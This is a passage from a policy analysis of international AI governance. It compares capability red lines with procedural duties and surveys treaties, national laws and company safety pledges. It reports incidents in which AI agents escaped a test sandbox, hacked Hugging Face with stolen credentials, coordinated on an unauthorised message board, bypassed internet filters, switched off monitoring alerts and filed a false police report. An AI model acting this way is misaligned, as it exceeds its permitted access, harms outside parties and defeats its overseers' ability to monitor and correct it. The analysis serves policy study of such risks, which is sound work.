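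States could also exempt approved users, such as vaccine laboratories or the security services. But a capability red line forbids the model itself, so keeping a model for approved users would still breach it. A treaty that allowed such a model would restrict access to the capability instead of prohibiting it. Governments may prefer a rule about access, since participants in London thought the strategic value of offensive weapons capabilities gave states a strong reason not to restrain themselves.

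### Once the weights are public

A capability red line is weakest after a developer has published a model's weights. If a regulator had accepted the Fudan claim in 2024, it could have fined Meta or ordered the company to stop offering Llama 3.1, but it could not have deleted the copies other people already held. AISI reports that removing a published model's safeguards takes few resources, and that the developer can't fix the weaknesses people find later.

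Inspectors could apply the limit before a developer publishes a model's weights. They could test the model as an attacker would use it, with its refusals removed and good scaffolding added, and require it to stay further below the limit than a model that remains on the developer's servers. The developer could also offer the model through its own servers for some months first, to give outsiders time to find what its tests had missed.

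Even a well-run system of this kind mainly delays the spread of a capability. In late 2025, AISI estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and it expects any given capability to become cheaper to build. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still create an "adaptation buffer", which gives defenders time to prepare before the capability is widely available. That is a good reason to delay publication, but a red line could not credibly guarantee that the capability will never exist.

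### What an inspector from another state would need

A foreign inspector would first have to learn which models exist. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and some may never reach the market, according to Inc. Russia's report on a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026. Outsiders also often cannot check whether developers follow their own limits. An inspector who tested only public products would miss the models most likely to have a prohibited capability. Participants in London suggested that companies renting out computing power should log and disclose large AI workloads, which would at least show inspectors where to look.

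The inspector must then be sure that the model under test is the one the developer uses. A model is a file that someone can copy or alter, unlike the missiles that arms-control inspectors count. The London participants favoured cryptographic commitments, which are tamper-proof records that a developer makes before release. A developer could register a digital fingerprint of the model file, and the inspector could check that the file still matched it. But a match would not show what the model can do, or whether the developer has other, unregistered models.

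To measure the capability itself, the inspector would need access to the model with its refusals switched off, enough computing power and time to try good scaffolding, and full records of both failed and successful attempts. A government that granted this access for the biology line would be letting a rival's officials use a system that might help them build a weapon. The tests are also sensitive, so AISI does not publish details of its high-risk tasks. Companies would object that access exposes their trade secrets.

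An intermediary could reduce these problems. Participants in London discussed licensed third-party organisations that would audit models against limits set by governments. Two rival states could approve the same organisation and receive only its verdict, though each would have to trust that the other had not influenced it. States without their own testers could use another country's. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, is opening AISI's expertise to other countries, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

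On present evidence, replication across a standard test network is the closest to a checkable red line. The result is visible, inspectors can repeat the test on each new model, and each government can run it on its own copy of the network. States would still have to agree on how well defended the network should be, because models can already replicate across poorly defended ones. A red line on uplift for known biological weapons is the next closest, if states accept scores on computer tests. However, those scores overstate what novices can do in a laboratory, and trials with people take too long to inform each release decision. Power seeking has no agreed definition to test against, and the only conclusive test for novel weapons would be to make one.

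## Whether procedural duties restrain developers

The main objection to a purely procedural minimum standard is that a developer can follow every required procedure and still do something dangerous. This is possible in principle, but how much it matters depends on whether planning, testing and reporting change what companies do. Other industries have a longer record on this than AI does.

### Pollution plans in fourteen states

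In the early 1990s, fourteen American states began to require factories to plan how they would use fewer toxic chemicals. Such a duty can be very light. Massachusetts, for example, doesn't require firms to follow their plans. The economist Lori Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tracked just over 31,000 plants in states with and without such laws. She found that plants under a planning law cut their toxic releases by more pounds than the others did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. According to Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, she estimated in related work that the extra reduction was nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants.

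This result counts against the view that planning rules are only paperwork. But Coglianese and Nash, writing up a Harvard workshop, also describe weaker results. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing plants, those whose customers required them to adopt an environmental management system reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but no improvement in other respects. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme and cut their pollution, though many of the cuts came before the programme began. Water quality in Boston's Charles River improved significantly after the federal environment agency set a public goal for it, but the researchers who studied the case attributed much of the improvement to inspections and enforcement.

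Planning seems to work best when it uncovers savings. A firm that has to look for ways to use less solvent may find some that pay for themselves, which gives it its own reason to adopt them. Workshop participants doubted that planning alone would lead a firm to make a large investment or change its business strategy. They thought firms without enough incentive might "simply go through the motions".

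Frontier developers often face this harder case. Some precautions are in their own interest, since no company wants its agents damaging its own servers, but delaying a release or giving up a model costs the developer a great deal and mostly protects other people. Uneven compliance is also a bigger problem than it is with pollution, where a law that lowers the average succeeds even if some plants ignore it. A single AI developer that follows the procedures without reducing the risk could be enough to cause an epidemic.

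Another weakness of the pollution figures is that they come from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on similar plans, points out that closer monitoring may raise or lower the releases that firms report, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A register of AI incidents would have the same problem, since a rise in reported incidents could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies were reporting more honestly.

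### What became of the Seoul promises

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing their own risks. By late 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a document is about the easiest promise for a company to keep, and anyone can check whether it has done so. This failure rate is therefore a poor sign for the promises that outsiders can't check.

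Existing frameworks are not very informative. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who in the company is responsible. The scores were low, though Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. A more serious problem is that many commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had done what it promised. Stelling and colleagues add that new laws increasingly rely on these frameworks, so the vagueness can carry over into legal duties.

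Companies did act on some earlier promises. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven companies that first signed the voluntary White House commitments what they had done to meet them. It found progress on technical measures such as watermarking and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 signatories and found clear disparities between the first seven and those that joined afterwards. Companies that sign a voluntary text later may not act on it as the first signatories did.

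### A pledge its author could rewrite

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

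A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world may be no safer. But the change removed the restraint in the situation where it would have burdened the company most. Under a minimum standard that only required each developer to publish a framework and follow it, Anthropic could comply both before and after the revision, although the two versions would lead to opposite decisions in a close race.

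The same case supports some international minimum standard. Anthropic's exception, like OpenAI's clause on rivals, would lose its justification if competitors had to pause too, but not if they only shared a duty to publish.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*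 (2026) concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to understand how the test was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July and announced this the next day. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterwards. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute counted nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents across ten of its own evaluation runs.

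OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, partly in response to the break-in. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the company's internet filters and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The pause didn't prevent OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Terra in October.

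People who distrust procedures can point out that OpenAI already had a safety framework, a supposedly isolated test environment and monitoring, and that none of them stopped the attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. No court has tested these claims, but OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, which shows that its monitoring had failed.

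The break-in is also awkward for advocates of testing because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, which is supposed to reveal danger before the public is exposed to it. Bonta complains that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models while it experiments with them, but capability tests require this, including those that would enforce a ban. The minimum standard should therefore include rules on how developers isolate and monitor a model under test, whatever else it contains.

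The opposite reading is that the system worked after a bad start. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI had announced the incident, published a technical report, let outsiders investigate, tightened its controls and slowed its training. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing such incidents, in which it committed to erring on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

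If that reading refers to legal duties, it gives them too much credit. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident did not trigger California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier models. Most of what followed was OpenAI's own choice.

| Response | Basis |
|---|---|
| Announcement of 21 July | OpenAI's decision |
| Technical report and outside investigations in August | OpenAI's decision |
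| Pauses in training | OpenAI's decision |
| Disclosure framework of 16 September | OpenAI's decision |
| Answers to the attorney general's subpoena of 1 October | Legal obligation, though the state alleges that OpenAI gave little beyond public material |
| Changes to testing under a court order | Requested by California in November, with no ruling yet |

These decisions were made under some outside pressure. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet for long. But Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI's agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The press reports about it that plaintiffs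 cite in a separate lawsuit date from 23 September. A government in Australia's position gains a lot from a duty to report across borders, since it has no authority over the developer and may not notice the intrusion itself.

### Penalties on paper

Penalties for breaching existing procedural laws vary a good deal. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide revenue, while California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have been fined under any of these laws.

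This is partly because the laws are new, but SB 53 also has gaps. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared it with the EU's AI Act and found that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report near misses and has no mechanism for adding up related incidents that are each too small to count. It also has no way to escalate a case on the grounds that the harm would be irreversible. The Hugging Face attack wasn't covered for a different reason, which is that the models involved were still in testing.

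California therefore turned to older law. Bonta is suing under the state's unfair competition statute, which covers deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law. He wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI has told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed attacks. If a court treated each incident as a violation by both named defendants, the penalty would be about $400,000, but it might count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it develops and tests its models, which could hurt the company much more.

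OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened.

The lawsuit could give companies' voluntary procedures some legal force. If a developer tells the public that it tests under strict controls but does not, a court may find that it deceived its customers. But a company that promises little, or makes only vague promises, gives a prosecutor less to disprove, so a law that relies on companies' own statements may encourage the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues criticise.

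Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law on 12 November. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If the warning is right, no fine could be proportionate to the worst case, and fines can deter only the carelessness that precedes it.

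Procedural duties may still restrain developers. Coglianese and Nash mention that some firms known for environmental leadership had earlier faced major enforcement actions, which made their managers take environmental issues seriously. AI developers had not yet faced such actions when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Audit, minimum content and the power to halt

Outside audits would address the dependence on what companies choose to reveal. Some members of Congress have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. An auditor with enough time and access to OpenAI's test environment in June might have found the weakness that the agents found in July. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, which suggests that a minimum standard should specify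 which records auditors can see. It should also specify who acts on the findings. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models have the power to act on what they find. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

Auditors also need definite requirements to check. A minimum standard could provide these by listing measures that every company's framework must include, such as isolating agents from the internet during cyber tests, monitoring them continuously and reporting any escape within a set number of hours. The list would limit what a company could delete from its framework under competitive pressure, as Anthropic deleted its pledge.

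OpenAI, which had earlier opposed SB 53, asked for an extension of this kind in August. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its definition of an incident covers only conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not the false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police, which the advocacy groups cite in their complaint. The definition also seems to exclude attacks on a developer's own systems. According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A regulator would want to know about that before anything happened to an outsider.

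The power to halt answers the objection most directly, because it lets someone other than the developer stop whatever is dangerous. It is also the hardest feature to enact. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that included a "kill switch" for AI systems that went rogue. He thought it would burden the state's leading AI companies, according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*. A year later he signed SB 53, which has no such requirement and applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Bonta is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing, four months after the attack.

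A regulator could not have stopped the July attack while it was under way, because even OpenAI didn't know about it. But it could have suspended similar tests from 21 July until an outside expert had checked the new safeguards. An agent's escape on 20 September, after OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its controls, suggests that a suspension would have been worthwhile. The regulator would have needed a standard for deciding when testing could resume. If that standard required only that the company finish its review, the suspension would be just another procedural duty. Like a certifier, the regulator can refuse permission only if the floor states, at least roughly, how much risk is too much.

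## What states have agreed to so far on AI

No group of states has agreed on how much risk from a frontier model is too much. Governments have mostly signed either rules against particular uses of AI or promises to test models, share information and keep talking. The rules against uses have much more support, measured by signatures and votes. More than 150 states have voted for steps towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the latest official list for the Paris Call has nine. But these figures come from very different forums, and hardly anyone has asked governments to ban a capability.

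The table lists the main texts by date. The counts for the Call for Control and the Paris Call come from lists published by the President of the Republic of Finland and the Government of the Netherlands.

| Date | Text | Content | Legal force | States | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Principles, including a use prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance | Not binding | 193 | China joined; the United States was not a UNESCO member |
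| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Shared description of frontier risks | Not binding | 28 and the EU | Both joined |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Promise to develop trigger thresholds | Not binding | 27 and the EU | Only the United States joined |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Mainly process duties for states | Binding on states that ratify it | Nine and the EU on the opening day | Only the United States signed |
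| November 2024 | US-China statement on nuclear weapons | Use prohibition | Not binding | Two | Both joined |
| November 2025 | UN committee vote on autonomous weapons | Steps towards rules on a use | Recommendation | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining | The United States voted against; China abstained |
| November 2025 | UN committee vote on AI in nuclear command | Limits on a use | Recommendation | 115 for, 8 against, 44 abstaining | The United States voted against |
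| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control | Process duties, and a trigger that convenes states | Not binding | 20 and the European Commission | Neither joined |
| 25 September 2026 | US-China dialogue on AI | Talks and a channel for incidents | Not binding | Two | Both joined |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Process duties | Not binding | Nine | Neither joined |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown Call to Action | Investment in AI capacity | Not binding | Issued by the summit | No national signatures reported |

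The table omits the Global Call for AI Red Lines because individuals and organisations signed it, not states. Its signatories include former presidents, who can lobby their successors but cannot make commitments on their behalf.

### Six, nine or eighteen

The reported number of signatories to the Paris Call rose within two weeks. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, first reported six signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the day after the meeting, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, whose leaders had also taken part. On 23 November, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

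The Dutch figure is safer to cite because it comes with names. Macron was also counting leaders, which can give a higher number than counting states. The Call for Control, for example, has 22 signatures but represents only 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed it and one signature belongs to the European Commission.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are on both lists, so 24 states back at least one of the two texts. None is in Latin America, and India is also missing. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes Singapore as the only Asian country to back the Call for Control, although Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are also on the list. The leaders left the Call open for others to endorse.

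### Two votes on weapons

Limits on AI in weapons have won larger majorities than any other limits on AI. In November 2025 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, backed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024.

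These 156 states urged the countries already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of a possible agreement, with a view to negotiating later. Their vote banned nothing and did not commit them to accepting any draft.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons show that majority support may not be enough to produce a treaty. In an interview with Mark Leon Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces the subject to 2013, when a UN human rights expert warned that such weapons might target civilians automatically. In 2014 governments took it up under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially inhumane arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block a result that most of them want. Guterres had asked for a binding treaty by 2026,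 but Goldberg and Dwan discuss a recent setback in the negotiations.

Part of the disagreement is over what the red line would cover. In a 2022 working paper, China supported prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal weapons that operate without any human intervention, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban without giving up much. A red line on frontier models could likewise attract signatures if no real system met its definition.

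In the second vote, also in November 2025, the committee backed a resolution on AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Supporters of the resolution wanted humans to keep control of the systems through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it. Yet according to the White House's summary of their November 2024 meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

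The two American positions can be reconciled. The presidency changed hands between them, and a nuclear power may accept a principle in a statement with its main rival but refuse to let a hundred other states tell it how to run its command systems. The vote is therefore weak evidence about whether the United States objects to the principle itself, though it suggests that a state's support for a text can depend on the forum.

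### What Washington and Beijing have said

The Trump administration objects to international rules on AI in general, including procedural duties as well as prohibitions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that too many international bodies had advocated burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump took the same position in his speech to the General Assembly in September 2026, rejecting any "globalist scheme".

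American refusals since 2025 are weak evidence about which kinds of content the United States objects to. It did not sign the Paris Call, which consists of procedures, and it voted against the resolutions on weapons, which concern uses. Under President Biden it had joined several kinds of texts, including the Seoul statement on thresholds.

China's official position is much more favorable to international rules. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government argued that AI should always remain under human control, that governments should test and assess systems according to their level of risk, and that developing countries should have a larger say. It also supported discussing an international institution within the UN. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Much of this resembles the Call for Control, though China did not join it.

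China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and the Paris AI summit statement in February 2025, which about sixty countries supported and the United States refused to sign. But China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, even though it was also voluntary. The convener may be part of the reason. China may want an international institution but be reluctant to endorse one on terms written by Western and allied governments. It may also have disliked the shared thresholds in the Seoul statement, since they would eventually apply to Chinese models.

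Senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reports in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

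The two sides described the result differently. According to the American account, both had agreed to the term "super intelligence". The Chinese statement of 26 September refers to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026), and Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". A dialogue on superintelligence would be closer to the concerns of red-line supporters than a dialogue on AI, which could be about trade, military systems or access to chips.

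The United States and China, the two main states hosting frontier developers, have one rule on a use of AI and one arrangement for talking about incidents, neither of which limits what their companies may build. No inspectors check compliance with the rule, and neither government has yet shown that it will report an embarrassing incident to the other.

### Laws in twenty jurisdictions

A government's own laws show what it will accept better than the declarations it signs, because signing a declaration requires little of it. The survey by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026, covers nineteen countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer by the survey's definition. The countries include Brazil, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. One purpose of the survey was to see whether an international agreement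 on red lines could draw on national rules.

Five researchers searched official gazettes, databases of statutes and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026, working from the original texts. To count, a law or policy document had to define general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or address a risk specific to such systems. The researchers extracted every provision in four areas: systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and monitoring for breaches, and serious incident reporting. If a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. They interviewed experts on Canada, Chile and Japan, and asked outside experts to check their results for the other jurisdictions.

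The 101 documents reviewed contain 382 provisions, of which only 85, or 22 per cent, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together more than half, while ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions.

Far more of the prohibitions forbid a use of AI (90) than a capability (24). The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability prohibitions. None of the prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect. Only one covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive cyber capabilities, although both subjects appear on every major list of proposed red lines.

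The evaluation provisions are even weaker, so this is less encouraging for supporters of procedural rules than it first appears. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have at least one such provision, but only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. The table compares the evaluation provisions with the two main kinds of prohibition.

| Type of provision | Number found | Share in binding law |
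|---|---|---|
| Use prohibitions | 90 | About half |
| Capability prohibitions | 24 | About a fifth |
| Evaluation and verification | 136 | About 4 per cent |

Governments have written about testing more often than they have banned anything, but most of their binding rules are bans on uses. A plausible reason, offered by Schwab and colleagues, is that prohibitions are most common where a country already had a suitable law. A country that already punishes sexual images of children can extend the offence to AI-generated images without creating a new regulator. The high rate of binding bans therefore shows that states can easily extend old offences, not that they would find it easy to ban a new kind of model.

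Procedural rules also differ in ways that matter for a common minimum standard. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Korea sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but not Korea's. Schwab and colleagues write in the summary of their survey that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Their detailed results complicate this finding, because they include an article of Korean law that applies to the company that built the model.

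Incident reporting is the least developed area. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Outside the EU, no provider of a general-purpose model has a binding duty to report serious incidents. None of the twenty has a binding duty to report near misses, though the Paris signatories recognised these as worth sharing.

Schwab and colleagues infer that governments can close many gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. For example, a country that already has a model-testing institute could give a regulator the power to act on its findings. They also judge that common definitions, including those of the capabilities that red lines would forbid, would do more to align national rules than any single new law or declaration. They present this as an opinion about what to do first, not as a result of the survey.

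The first inference is sound, since no treaty prevents a parliament from giving its regulator more power, but it does not follow that agreement on procedures would be easier to reach internationally. The survey covers what governments have written, while the dispute over an international minimum standard is about what they would accept if asked. These governments also have little reason to ban capabilities that no company on their territory is close to building, which may be why they have written nothing about such bans.

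The study has other limits. The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for their variety, so the percentages do not describe the world. They left out the United States and China, as well as rules on defence and national security, where a government might well put a rule on weapons. Nobody on the team read four of the languages well, so they relied partly on AI translation for those. One author works for The Future Society, which co-leads the campaign for red lines, though the finding that existing law offers little to build on does little to help the campaign.

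The main limitation is that the researchers coded the wording of rules, not their effect. A Japanese expert told them that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a country with no binding AI law can still put pressure on companies. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. The 22 per cent figure therefore probably understates how much of this material companies follow.

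### Would states refuse a capability ban?

On the simplest reading of the record, states favour bans on uses and tolerate procedures, but there is almost no evidence that they reject bans on capabilities. None of the texts in the first table would have required signatories to prevent a model with a given ability from existing. Governments have not been presented with a capability red line, so the lack of signatures on one is evidence of neither rejection nor acceptance.

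The Seoul statement is the nearest thing to a test of the claim that governments back away as soon as capabilities are mentioned. In it, 27 nations promised to develop shared thresholds. That is more states than signed either the Call for Control or the Paris Call, even though thresholds are supposed to be the harder subject. These figures don't support the claim, but little should be made of them, because the ministers promised to develop thresholds without having to accept any particular one.

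Differences between the forums distort the comparison further. All UN members can vote in the First Committee, even if they have little interest in the subject, and a government that takes no side is still recorded as absent or abstaining. The Paris meeting had only about fifty participants. Al Bayan lists leaders from eight countries besides France, all of which are on the Dutch list of signatories. The only other national government it mentions is the United States, whose treasury secretary took part. Nine signatures therefore represent nearly every government in the meeting, while 156 votes represent about four-fifths of the UN's members. These counts don't show how much support either text would have received in the other forum.

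A state can also support a General Assembly resolution without changing its laws or admitting inspectors, and other governments cannot take it to court if it later ignores the text. The same is true of the Call for Control and the Paris Call, so all of these texts differ more from a treaty than from one another. The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to Schwab and colleagues, it covers AI systems in general, and the jurisdictions in their survey that negotiated or signed it took on no duty specific to general-purpose models. The convention requires each party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses, which means the negotiating states agreed on a procedure for considering red lines but left each country to decide what they should be.

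That is modest evidence for the procedural camp, since it comes from a text with legal consequences. But it is only one treaty, and its drafters were concerned with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not with whether a company may build a model that can copy itself.

A third difficulty is that the states behind the longest lists do not include those where companies build frontier models. None of the 24 states behind the Call for Control and the Paris Call hosts a frontier developer under Schwab and colleagues' definition. France and Canada come closest, but by outside estimates their leading companies, Mistral AI and Cohere, have trained no model above the survey's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American.

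The political analyst Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that states in this position can do little to constrain frontier development through their own rules. He also argues that international instruments will not bind the United States, because it treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that these governments should concentrate on how people deploy AI. If he is right, ten more signatures on the Paris Call would change very little.

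Leicht's argument applies less well to the Paris Call than to the Call for Control, because companies signed the Paris Call alongside governments. The Dutch list includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so company promises cover part of American frontier development even though the American government did not sign. The list does not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The promises are voluntary, and none of the governments that signed can easily enforce them against a company in California. Still, nine states and three large American companies may have more influence on frontier models than twenty states alone.

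An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development. If their new incident channel worked, it would cover more of the relevant companies than any text from 2026, but other states would still have no right to the information. A minimum standard written by those two governments alone could also leave out what smaller countries want, such as compensation when a foreign model damages a local bank.

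### What brings in the rest of the world

Many states that are wary of safety rules support provisions on access to AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote. The United States led the first, on safe and trustworthy AI for development, and China led the second, on helping countries build their own AI capacity. Both are broad and undemanding, but no text on frontier safety has had comparable support.

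Dwan helped to negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, a set of principles that states adopted in September 2024. She told Goldberg that AI safety met "quite a fair bit of pushback" during the negotiations. Some developing countries suspected that safety would be used to deny them the technology. They feared another version of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons while the others promise not to acquire them. Dwan now sees more agreement that governments need to discuss safety and risk management.

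That suspicion is a particular problem for capability red lines. A country without a frontier developer could reasonably ask whether a ban on dangerous models would also keep useful ones from its hospitals and universities, or let the leading companies keep their lead. Common testing rules can raise the same worry if only rich countries can afford the tests. The Call for Control tries to address this worry by asking for oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

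The demand for access was even clearer at the Bridgetown summit. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also wanted regional pools of processors that would give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said they had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Many of these governments would probably prefer a minimum standard that offered computing power and help with testing to one that only imposed restrictions, whether those were red lines or procedural duties.

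### The deadline for red lines

As of early December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement on red lines that the Global Call wanted by the end of the year. Nor do they appear to have taken either of the smaller steps its organisers suggested, a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines or a ministerial statement launching negotiations. The Call for Control comes closest to such a statement. Its signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could respond when models cross capability thresholds, but they did not name a red line or open negotiations on one.

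The timetable for procedures is longer. Xinhua reports that in Bridgetown, Guterres urged states to develop his proposed risk framework within a year. That would mean by November 2027, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to that date.

The year brought a burst of diplomacy, driven in large part by events. A Chatham House study cited by Schwab and colleagues had argued that governments could coordinate meaningfully on AI only after a cross-border crisis, and only where they had existing institutions to build on. The break-in at Hugging Face was a small version of such a crisis. Ten weeks later, leaders issued the Call for Control, whose case begins with AI systems that had evaded the safeguards of their tests and gained access to real-world systems.

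## What earlier treaties show about breadth and depth

States have long used treaties to control dangerous technologies, sometimes by prohibiting a weapon and sometimes by requiring procedures. If one approach reliably attracted more members, that would be useful evidence about what an AI minimum standard should contain. But membership figures can mislead, because a treaty may attract many states by requiring little of them.

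### Easy music

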